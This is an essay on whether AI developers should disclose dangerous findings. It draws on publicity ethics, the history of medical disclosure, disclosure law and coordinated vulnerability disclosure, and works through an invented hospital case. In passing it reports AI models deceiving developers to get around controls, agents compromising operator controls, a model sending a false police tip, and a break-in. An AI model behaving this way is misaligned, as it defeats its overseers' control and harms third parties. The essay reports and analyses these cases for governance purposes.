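Voters also need information to control what companies and governments do. They can't ask for a law against a danger they have never heard of, or vote out a minister who ignored it. Transformer quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, as saying that deliberative regulation is "simply impossible" if the public has no idea what companies are building. Voters can elect people to handle secrets for them, as they do with military intelligence, but that works only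 if those people learn the secrets. The US Atomic Energy Commission kept its new worst-case figures from Congress, so legislators could not weigh them either.

These two claims apply to different people. An Australian can't vote in the United States, but an American company's model can still break into her country's health service. An American who faces little personal danger from a model may still want a say in whether companies build it.

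Neither claim is absolute, since a large enough harm can outweigh it. But if silence and disclosure would do about equal harm, a right to know is a reason to disclose, whereas comparing the harms alone would not settle the choice. Anyone who wants silence therefore has to show that disclosure would do much more harm.

### Could the policy be announced?

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is "incompatible with publicity". One of his examples is a large state that plans to annex a small neighbour whose land divides its own. If the large state announced the principle behind its plan, small states would unite against it. Kant took this need for secrecy as a sign that the plan was unjust.

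The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) describes some weaknesses in the test. Police who announced the date of a raid on the mafia would catch nobody, yet the raid is not unjust. A ruler strong enough to ignore all opposition could announce almost any policy, even an unjust one, and still carry it out. The philosopher David Luban suggests that the need for secrecy should count against a policy only if people would obstruct it for morally good reasons. Citizens trying to stop a company from endangering them have such a reason, while gangsters hiding from the police do not.

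If a developer announced that it would hide any finding that might lead voters to restrict its work, voters would object with good reason, so the policy fails the test. A policy of calling a model safe whenever the truth might cause panic also fails, because once people knew of it, nobody would believe the developer's reassurances, even the true ones. But a developer could openly adopt a policy like that of Google's Project Zero, which announces each software flaw promptly and holds back the details.

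Sissela Bok turned the test into a procedure in *Lying* (1978). People who want to deceive others should ask whether they could justify it to reasonable people, including some of those they would deceive. Bok did not trust liars to judge their own case, because they tend to overrate their good motives and overlook the damage. She thought a democratic government could justify a deceptive practice only if people could debate it openly and consent to it in advance. Unmarked police cars are one example, since drivers know that such cars exist but not where they are.

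According to *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, Bok defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive, so silence is not a lie. She was more tolerant of secrecy than of lying, but much less tolerant of it when the people keeping the secret have power over others.

### One secret or a rule about secrets

The public can't debate whether to hide a particular finding without revealing it, but people can debate a general rule in advance. US agencies already have such a rule, which lets them refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists when its existence is itself sensitive. This is known as a Glomar response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a rule like this can pass Kant's test if the public can discuss the accepted grounds for refusal and somebody checks how officials use them.

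A developer's promise to withhold information only when this serves the public would permit almost any secret, though hardly anyone would object to it. A useful rule would name the acceptable reasons for secrecy, limit how long it can last and provide for an outside check. Reporters and courts could then point to cases where the developer had broken the rule.

Announcing a rule for delaying some findings also changes how people interpret a developer's silence. Those who don't know about the delays will take silence as a sign that the developer has found nothing. Once they know, they will learn less from silence, and some will worry more. A defender of secrecy might therefore prefer to hide findings one at a time and hope that nobody notices the pattern, but this leaves people with false confidence, and they would have good reason to reject the practice if asked.

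### Sidgwick's case for hidden exceptions

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher, defended the opposite view. As a utilitarian, he judged actions by the total happiness they produce. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he argued that it may be right to do in secret what "it would be wrong to do in the face of the world".

Sidgwick reasoned that some actions do good only while they are rare. A well-judged lie might make people happier, but if everyone agreed that such lies were acceptable, people would become less reluctant to lie and would tell many more bad ones. He contrasted lying with celibacy, which would also be disastrous if everyone practised it. Society can safely approve of celibacy in public because most people will still want to marry.

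Sidgwick added that people who believe secrecy can make an action right should keep that belief fairly secret too. A developer who accepted his argument could hide a finding that would cause a deadly rush, and might even conclude that it should keep assuring everyone that it hides nothing. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have sided with Sidgwick in recent years. Brad Hooker replies to them in *Publicity in morality*. He defends the requirement that moral rules be suitable for everyone to know and to use in justifying their behaviour to one another.

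Sidgwick is easier to challenge on his assumptions than with examples, since anyone can invent a case in which one secret saves a million lives. He reserved the most extreme concealment for cases where people could reasonably expect perfect secrecy, but AI companies' secrets often leak. He also imagined an "enlightened few" who weigh everyone's happiness fairly, and an executive whose company is about to sell shares is badly placed to do that. If the few people who know about a danger misjudge it, nobody else can correct them.

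### Doctors who hid cancer

For centuries, doctors kept potentially harmful news from their patients. *Talking to patients about cancer*, a 1996 editorial in the British Medical Journal, recalls that the French physician Samuel de Sorbière considered telling patients the truth in 1672. He thought this might seriously jeopardise medical practice and concluded that the idea would not catch on.

Donald Oken reported in 1961 that 90% of 219 doctors surveyed in Chicago preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. According to *Promoting patient participation in the cancer consultation*, doctors of that period believed the news would cause so much fear, anxiety and loss of hope that patients would do worse. For *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (1979), Novack, Plumer and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to 699 medical staff at a university hospital. Of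 the 264 who replied, 97% preferred to tell patients.

Those who favoured telling may have been more likely to reply. But even if all 435 non-respondents had preferred silence, about 37% of the whole group would have favoured telling, compared with 10% at most in 1961. The change was therefore large, although the two surveys covered different hospitals.

Both groups of doctors said their policy came mainly from clinical experience, from which one group had apparently learned that the truth harms patients and the other that patients can bear it. Novack and colleagues concluded that doctors in both periods were relying on emotional conviction rather than proper studies. A doctor who never tells patients can't find out how they would have taken the news, and an official who always withholds warnings for fear of panic has the same problem.

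The reversal does not prove that the doctors of 1961 had misjudged their patients. Treatments had improved by the late 1970s, so a diagnosis was more useful to the patient. Doctors had also become more afraid of lawsuits, and the public had come to expect more information.

### What patients wanted and how they reacted

Many people had wanted to know all along. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients in Saudi Arabia* cites American polls from 1948, 1955 and 1962 in which 60–64% of adults said a person with cancer should be told. Some doctors have continued to misjudge what patients want. In a later survey, *Truth Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care*, 94% of patients wanted to hear any prognosis, but 21% of doctors believed their patients wanted to hear only about curable disease.

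Some people don't want to be told all the bad news. *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis*, a study in an Islamic cultural setting, found that 84% of patients wanted doctors to disclose a cancer diagnosis, but only 36% wanted them to disclose a poor prognosis. Many doctors are also reluctant to discuss death. In *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer Near the End of Life* (2001), doctors said they would give a frank estimate of survival only 37% of the time, even if the patient asked for one.

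News can harm even people who want to hear it. A 2012 study of more than six million Swedes by Fang Fang and colleagues found that the suicide rate in the week after a cancer diagnosis was more than twelve times the rate among people without cancer. The risk to any one patient was small, about 1 in 20,000 during that week, and the illness itself may explain part of the increase. Doctors' old fear of telling patients therefore had some basis, but they had kept nearly all their patients ignorant because of a danger that affected very few.

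### Therapeutic privilege

The law still allows a small part of the old practice. Under an exception called therapeutic privilege, a doctor may withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health. In *Canterbury v Spence* (1972), an American appeals court heard the case of a 19-year-old who suffered paralysis after a back operation. His surgeon had not told him that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis, and said that doing so would have been unwise.

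The court accepted that some patients become too distraught to make a rational decision. But it held that a doctor may not keep quiet just because the patient might refuse treatment, and that a doctor who is justified in keeping quiet may still have to tell a close relative. It also required the doctor to produce evidence that the privilege to withhold information applied, since the doctor usually has that evidence. By the same reasoning, a developer that withholds a finding to avoid panic should have to show why it expects panic.

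The UK Supreme Court case *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) is an even closer parallel to some AI secrets. Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor didn't tell her, and the baby suffered severe injuries. The doctor said that most women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. The court ruled that therapeutic privilege does not allow doctors to prevent patients from making an informed choice.

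A developer that hides a finding because voters would demand a pause is acting like Montgomery's doctor. A pause may be a mistake, but the developer should tell people the facts and then argue against it. A developer that withholds a finding because it expects people to die in a rush to escape has a better case for an exception.

Even in medicine, the exception for harmful information hardly ever succeeds. *Hii Chii Kok v Ooi Peng Jin London Lucien*, a commentary on a Singapore case, quotes an assessment that no court had accepted therapeutic privilege as a defence. It also notes that the judges in *Montgomery* did not define how serious the harm must be. The American Medical Association's current guidance, *Withholding Information from Patients*, calls it unacceptable to withhold information without the patient's knowledge or consent, except in emergencies. Doctors may break bad news gradually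 but should follow a definite plan so that the delay does not become permanent.

### One patient or millions of people

A doctor can ask a patient how much she wants to know, choose a good moment to tell her and watch how she copes. A public warning reaches everyone at once, including people who would rather not hear it, and nobody can check how everyone copes. A harmful reaction too rare for one doctor ever to see could still affect many people in a national audience.

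A patient's fear seldom harms other patients, whereas a depositor's withdrawal can hurt everyone else at the bank. Medical law offers little guidance on such harm to others, because it mainly protects people's right to make choices about their own bodies. The medical parallel is therefore a strong argument against hiding news for people's own good, but a weaker one when their reactions would harm others.

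In other ways the public has a stronger claim to know than a patient does. A patient has chosen her doctor and can ask for a second opinion, but most people never agreed to the risks of an AI model and can't ask about a model they don't know exists. Doctors also have a professional duty to put the patient first, while a developer has investors to satisfy. A doctor's silence usually affects one person's decision, but a developer's silence may keep the news from people who could reduce the danger.

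### Kokotajlo on training AI in secret

Kokotajlo argued against secrecy in April 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it, and predicted they would try to keep AGI secret for longer. He expected their leaders to fear a public backlash, "general chaos", faster competition and a forced shutdown. He expected them to tell the White House anyway, partly so that the president would see any whistleblower as a traitor.

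Only a few dozen people would then be working out whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously. Kokotajlo thought this group would most likely end up trusting a superhuman system with goals they had not intended. If the system did work as intended, the same few people could gain unprecedented power. The first danger concerns results, while the second is closer to a matter of rights, because citizens would have lost control of their government even if the people in charge treated them well.

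Kokotajlo wants companies to tell the public what their most capable internal systems can do and publish their reasons for thinking them safe. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get closely monitored access, but companies would keep the model's weights secret, since someone could use those numbers to run a copy. He also wants chief executives to state publicly that training AGI in secret would be unethical and promise not to do it. This would be a publicity test in practice, since an executive who planned to train AGI in secret would have to refuse to make the statement or lie.

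The most obvious objection to disclosure is security. Monitoring could not stop 10,000 researchers from talking about what they saw, and rival states can learn from published capabilities what is worth stealing. Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but he thinks companies and officials exaggerate the harm. He notes that the Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from Stalin. Secrecy about AI may likewise leave American voters uninformed without stopping Chinese spies.

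Another objection is that openness would speed up the race to build AGI. Kokotajlo used to believe this, but he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway. His reply is less convincing for smaller companies, which can't spy as well as a government, so an announcement might show them that an approach works. A reader responding to Transformer's call for openness asked whether compulsory disclosure would drive AI development underground. If only American companies had to disclose, they would bear the burden while their Chinese rivals could read the results.

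These objections are strong reasons not to reveal how a system works, but much weaker reasons not to admit that it is dangerous. Kokotajlo argues that a company's explanation of why its system is safe would do little to help a rival build one faster. The encryption findings of 2026 fit part of his prediction, because the government heard about them months before the public did. The risk of attack was a good reason to keep the mathematics secret, but it did not justify keeping voters from knowing that AI had begun to threaten encryption.

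## How can alarming findings be disclosed, and who should decide?

At the end of 2026, an American company that discovers a dangerous ability in an unreleased AI model can usually legally keep it secret. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that no broad US law requires developers to publicly disclose dangerous behaviour or alarming new capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. Several narrower laws cover some of these cases.

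### What the law requires

Companies listed on a US stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. This rule now applies to Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November, but it covers a company's own systems and data, so it may not apply when the company's model breaks into someone else's systems. All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data was exposed in a breach, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misleads customers about a product's safety. A test result that stays inside the company will rarely trigger any of these duties.

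California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), goes further. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The term covers deaths or injuries that follow the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, and catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Only this kind of incident can count before anyone has been harmed. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably not count unless the models had also deceived OpenAI in this way.

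Other parts of the same law cover capability findings. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk. For models it uses only internally, it must send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. Developers in California can therefore mostly keep the public uninformed about an unreleased model, but they cannot legally give false reassurance. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the law also protects employees who report breaches of these duties, because the duties are legally binding.

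European rules centre on harm too. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and a code of practice sets deadlines for the companies that sign it. Once they learn that their model was involved, they have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, although it had signed this code. OpenAI was partly right, since a model that misbehaves during a test without hurting anyone may not cause a "serious incident". Signatories must also give the AI Office a report on each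 model's risks when they release it, but they must publish a summary only if it would help people assess or reduce those risks.

In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the group has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes guidance that three federal agencies published on 16 October. It asks companies to report any "control incident", in which an AI agent compromises its operator's controls by taking significant actions that nobody instructed. This includes near-misses and incidents that affect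 nobody outside the company. The guidance is much broader than California's definition, but companies are free to ignore the guidance.

Congress may make some of this compulsory. A House bill introduced in June would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026). By early December there were three more ambitious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, but none is law yet.

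### Telling a regulator and telling the public

Most of these rules send reports to officials, and the public may never see them. One good reason for this is that a regulator can use details that would be dangerous to publish, such as the log of an attack. Another is that confidentiality makes it less risky to be frank, since Hoefer observes that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, from a software company's news page, says that the Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents.

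American aviation faced the same problem. Pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the regulator that could suspend their licences, so since 1976 they have been able to send their reports to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes a penalty, but accidents and crimes are not covered.

California has adopted confidential reporting but, so far, little public disclosure. Its incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the versions sent to legislators may leave out what companies call trade secrets. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce an annual report that combines the incidents without names. A hospital manager could learn from it that a model had escaped its developer's control, but not whether the hospital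 was using that model. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California applies the law will influence AI governance elsewhere, so other governments may also withhold such details.

A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers a problem is of limited use unless the developer must also check promptly what its models have been doing. In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The company could have met a 15-day deadline of this kind, yet the police would still have waited more than two months to be told.

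### What developers promise

OpenAI set its own deadlines in September 2026. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) explains that any employee can flag a suspected case of model misbehaviour, and the safety and alignment teams then decide how much investigation it needs. The table compares OpenAI's deadlines with the legal ones.

| Rule | What must be reported | Deadline | Who is told |
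|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rule | Cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors | 4 business days after the company decides that they matter | The public |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State or other authorities |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days after the developer learns of its model's role | The EU's AI Office |
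| OpenAI's policy | Misbehaviour by its models | 6 business days, or 12 after a minor investigation, but no fixed limit for complex cases | The public |

OpenAI's is the only one of the four policies that commits the company to telling the public about misbehaviour that has harmed nobody, and it favours openness even when a case may turn out to be unimportant. Its weakness is the slow track, which will generally handle complex cases involving other organisations. The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches would presumably have gone there. An employee who thinks a case should be public can appeal to senior leaders, but nobody outside the company hears the appeal. The policy is also about misbehaviour, so it would not obviously apply to an obedient model that turned out to be very good at designing pathogens. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that, as of the end of November,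 companies still decided how, when and what to report.

Companies' published safety policies commit them to less than one might hope. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of these policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. Many of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development, so outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken its commitments. The scores measure written commitments, and some companies may do better or worse in practice.

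Outside reviewers could publish findings that a developer would prefer to withhold. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends a detailed report at least every three months, which is the most open of its four levels of publicity. A summary would give readers the main findings but not the evidence, and the developer might press for a near-miss to be left out because nobody was hurt. A detailed report lets other experts check the reasoning, although it takes longer to prepare and is more likely to expose a weakness.

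The same proposal would let developers remove sensitive information, but not merely unfavourable findings. The reviewers would keep control of the text and say whether any cuts affected their conclusions. Existing practice falls short of this. When METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, their agreement allowed OpenAI to remove almost any non-public information. Some agreements might also include an exit clause, under which a developer could block the findings and disclose only that a review took place.

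### Coordinated disclosure

Software security has the best-tested method for delaying publication without letting the delay become permanent. Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw first tells those who can fix it, and tells the public after a set time. It usually works like this:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker, with enough detail to reproduce it.
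2. The maker confirms the flaw and starts work on a repair, or patch. If several companies are affected, a neutral coordinator may bring them together.
3. The maker releases the patch and tells customers to install it.
4. The finder publishes the technical details, often about a month later, so that customers have time to update.

If a software flaw isn't patched by the deadline, the finder publishes it anyway. Google's Project Zero allows 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center normally allows 45. If attackers are already using the flaw, Project Zero shortens the deadline to seven days, because secrecy then mostly protects the attackers.

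A deadline is necessary because a maker bears the cost of a repair while its customers bear most of the risk of delay. Project Zero reported in 2019 that makers had met its deadline for about 96% of the flaws it found. Ashish Arora and colleagues compared how quickly makers repaired flaws before and after they became public, and found in 2010 that publication made a patch about two and a half times as likely at any given moment. Publication also helps attackers, so a deadline does the most good when the finder rarely has to publish an unrepaired flaw.

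Some finders don't set a deadline for disclosure. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws the company finds in other organisations' software, including those found by its AI tools. The policy left the timing open-ended by default when it was introduced. This is considerate towards the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software, but it gives up the pressure of a deadline.

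Private disclosure also becomes harder to manage as more companies have to be told. In June 2017, Google researchers told chipmakers about Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that affected most modern processors. The companies agreed to keep them secret until 9 January 2018, far beyond the usual 90 days, but the news leaked about a week early. Intel had not told the US government's computer emergency team, which learned of the flaws when the public did.

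### Findings that nobody can patch

Coordinated disclosure works less well for many AI findings. If a model can help a novice make a pathogen, researchers can't notify a maker and wait for a patch. The developer can restrict its own model, and governments can improve disease surveillance or tighten controls on the sale of synthetic DNA, but none of these measures removes the danger by a particular date. If the developer has already published the model's weights, it can't withdraw the model.

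A model that is good at finding software flaws poses a different problem, because makers can patch each flaw but the model may find more the following week. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic had so many unpatched flaws to report that they could not have used the deadlines for individual flaws to set a date for announcing the ability itself.

The most serious difference is that an AI developer usually both finds the problem and has to fix it. In software security, an outsider often finds the problem and can publish it if the maker does nothing. A developer that tests its own unreleased model faces no such threat and can extend its own deadline as often as it likes.

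A deadline can be useful if it applies to announcing the danger rather than fixing it. A developer could commit to publishing its conclusion within, say, 30 days, along with what it has done so far and what remains unsolved. An outside person or body would need to know the date and be able to publish if the developer missed it. This would limit how long the public went uninformed, even if the danger could not be fixed.

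### Warnings that people act on

Once a developer has decided to publish an alarming finding, the wording affects what people do. In a 1990 review of decades of research on emergency warnings, Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen found that people respond best when a source they believe tells them what the danger is, who is affected, what to do and by when. The message should also be specific and consistent with other messages.

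Leaving out the details does not make a warning less frightening. In a study published in 2016, Hamilton Bean and colleagues showed Americans short phone alerts about an imaginary nuclear explosion in a large city. Participants found the messages confusing, hard to believe and uninformative, but still frightening. The study was small and based on interviews and focus groups, but the danger was as unfamiliar to the participants as a dangerous AI model would be to most people.

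The CDC teaches health officials a similar approach in its manual *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication*. The manual has six principles: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect. The first two can conflict, because early facts are often incomplete. The CDC advises officials to say what they know, admit what they don't, and explain how they are finding out. It also recommends giving people something useful to do, partly because action restores a sense of control. On panic, the manual holds that conflicting messages from authorities are more dangerous than bad news. The record at Three Mile Island fits this advice better than the CDC's own conduct in some later epidemics does.

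Peter Sandman, an American risk communication consultant, proposed a well-known formula in which risk equals hazard plus outrage. Hazard is roughly how much harm something is likely to do, and outrage is how upsetting people find it. People feel more outrage when a risk is involuntary, unfamiliar, dreaded or controlled by someone else, and when those responsible seem untrustworthy. AI has nearly all of these features. A developer that responds to outrage only with statistics about hazard will seem not to understand why people are upset, and one that hides the hazard gives them another reason for outrage.

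Sandman and his colleague Jody Lanard used the phrase "panic panic" for officials' excessive fear of public panic. They argued that when people first hear of a new danger, they often overreact briefly, by checking the news constantly or taking precautions too early, and then settle down. They regarded this as a useful rehearsal and advised officials to guide it rather than ridicule it. Their advice rests more on experience than on experiments. Sandman also worked for mining and oil companies, and critics complained that reducing outrage could help a company defuse justified opposition. That concern is fair if the company calms people without reducing the hazard.

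### An invented case: hospital software

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model on a copy of a hospital records system. With the model's help, 14 of 20 people with ordinary computing skills break in, compared with 1 of 20 without it. The model also finds twelve unknown flaws in products from three software makers. The developer knows of no real attack.

The law would require little disclosure. Nobody has been hurt, so the developer has no critical safety incident to report in California. The state's definition of a catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so the law may not apply to a model that helps human attackers. A responsible developer could restrict the model inside the company, ask a second team to repeat the test, and follow a timetable like this one.

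| When | Who is told | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The government's cybersecurity agency | The test results and a list of the affected products |
| Days 1–3 | Each software maker | Full details of the flaws in its own products, with a 90-day deadline |
| Day 7 | Hospitals | Advice on defence, without details of the flaws |
| Day 14 | The public | The finding, its limits and what people should do |
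| 30 days after each patch | Security researchers and everyone else | Technical details of that flaw |

The agency hears first because it may know of attacks that the developer has missed, and it can ensure the makers take the report seriously. Each maker hears only about its own products, which reduces the damage from a leak. Hospitals are told a week before the public so they can test their backups and answer patients' questions. If attackers were already using one of the flaws, the hospitals would need the defence advice immediately, and the public announcement should follow within a day or two.

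The public hears on day 14, well before all the patches are ready. Waiting 90 days would give the makers more time but would also make a leak more likely. The announcement need not name any product, and criminals already know that hospital software has flaws. It might read:

> We and the national cybersecurity agency have found that a new AI model makes hospital computers much easier to attack. With its help, 14 of 20 people with ordinary computing skills broke into a copy of a hospital records system, compared with 1 of 20 without it. We have not released the model and know of no attack that used it, but other developers may soon have similar models. Hospitals should install security updates within 48 hours of release and check by 1 June that they can care for patients without computers. Patients should keep their appointments and call an ambulance in an emergency as usual. We will publish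 an update on 15 June.

The notice includes a sentence to patients because some people who needed urgent care in 2020 stayed away from hospitals. The agency's name makes the warning more credible, and a joint text prevents the kind of confusion that arose when officials described the encryption weaknesses in two different ways. The notice does not promise that hospitals are safe, because nobody knows whether they are.

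Some information should stay unpublished even after the patches. The developer would withhold the working attack programs, the instructions that drew the best results from the model, any known ways around the model's safeguards, and the names of hospitals that had failed to update. It should say that it has withheld these things and why. California similarly requires developers who remove information from the documents they must publish to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and to keep the full version for five years.

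Patching the twelve flaws would not stop the model from finding more. The June update should therefore state under what conditions the developer would release the model, and whether hospitals and software makers will be able to use it for defence first.

### Who should decide on a delay?

In the invented case, the developer chose the 14 days itself. It was well placed to decide first because it had the test results and could restrict the model within hours. But it might also be about to sell shares or release the model. An internal appeal helps somewhat. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that reviewers take serious concerns to a senior safety officer, then to the board or another oversight body, and finally to the government. A board can overrule managers, though its members may share the managers' interest in a successful launch.

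A security agency knows more about attackers than any company does, and it is used to keeping secrets. But it has a conflict of interest, because it may want to use a flaw itself. The NSA reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years and used it for spying. It told Microsoft only after somebody had stolen its tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, the stolen tool became public in April, and in May criminals used it to spread the WannaCry software. According to Britain's National Audit Office, WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital and other health trusts and led to the cancellation of an estimated 19,000 appointments. The hospitals could have installed the patch, so the agency was not solely to blame. But an agency that both attacks and defends computers should not have the final say over what hospitals are told.

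An independent body would have less to gain from either silence or alarm. Biology offers a useful precedent. In 2011 two research teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A board of outside experts that advises the US government recommended that journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, the board reversed its recommendation, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other, and both appeared in full. The board had considered the conclusions separately from the methods, and its disagreement was on the record. But the process took months, the board could only advise, and one of the teams had already described its results at a conference. An AI body would have to work faster. It would also need experts who did not depend on the leading companies for their next job, and such experts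 are scarce.

Judges are even more independent. They can demand evidence, they must usually give reasons, and the losing side can appeal. They can also act quickly. In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled that the government could not stop the press from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, just over two weeks after the first newspaper article appeared. The court put a heavy burden of proof on the side that wanted secrecy. But judges may misunderstand technical risks. In 2008 a federal court ordered three students not to give a talk on flaws in Boston's transit cards, although everyone at the conference already had the slides. The transit authority had meanwhile put the students' confidential report into the public court file. Courts also can't act until somebody brings a case, which people can't do if they don't know that something is being kept secret.

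These strengths can be combined, and American securities law already does something similar by making disclosure the default and requiring someone outside the company to approve any delay for a limited time. A listed company must disclose a serious cybersecurity incident, but the attorney general can allow a delay of up to 30 days after finding that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The attorney general can extend the delay by up to another 30 days and, in extraordinary cases, by a final 60 on grounds of national security. Any further delay needs an order from the securities regulator.

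The attorney general is a political appointee, so an independent body would be a better choice for AI findings. A developer could delay an announcement for up to 14 days on its own authority, but would have to ask the body for any extension. The security agency would give evidence about attackers but have no vote. Because the hearing would be secret, someone would need to be assigned to argue for publication. Either side could appeal to a judge. Until a government sets up such a body, a developer could give an outside reviewer a sealed copy of its conclusion and the right to publish it on a fixed date.
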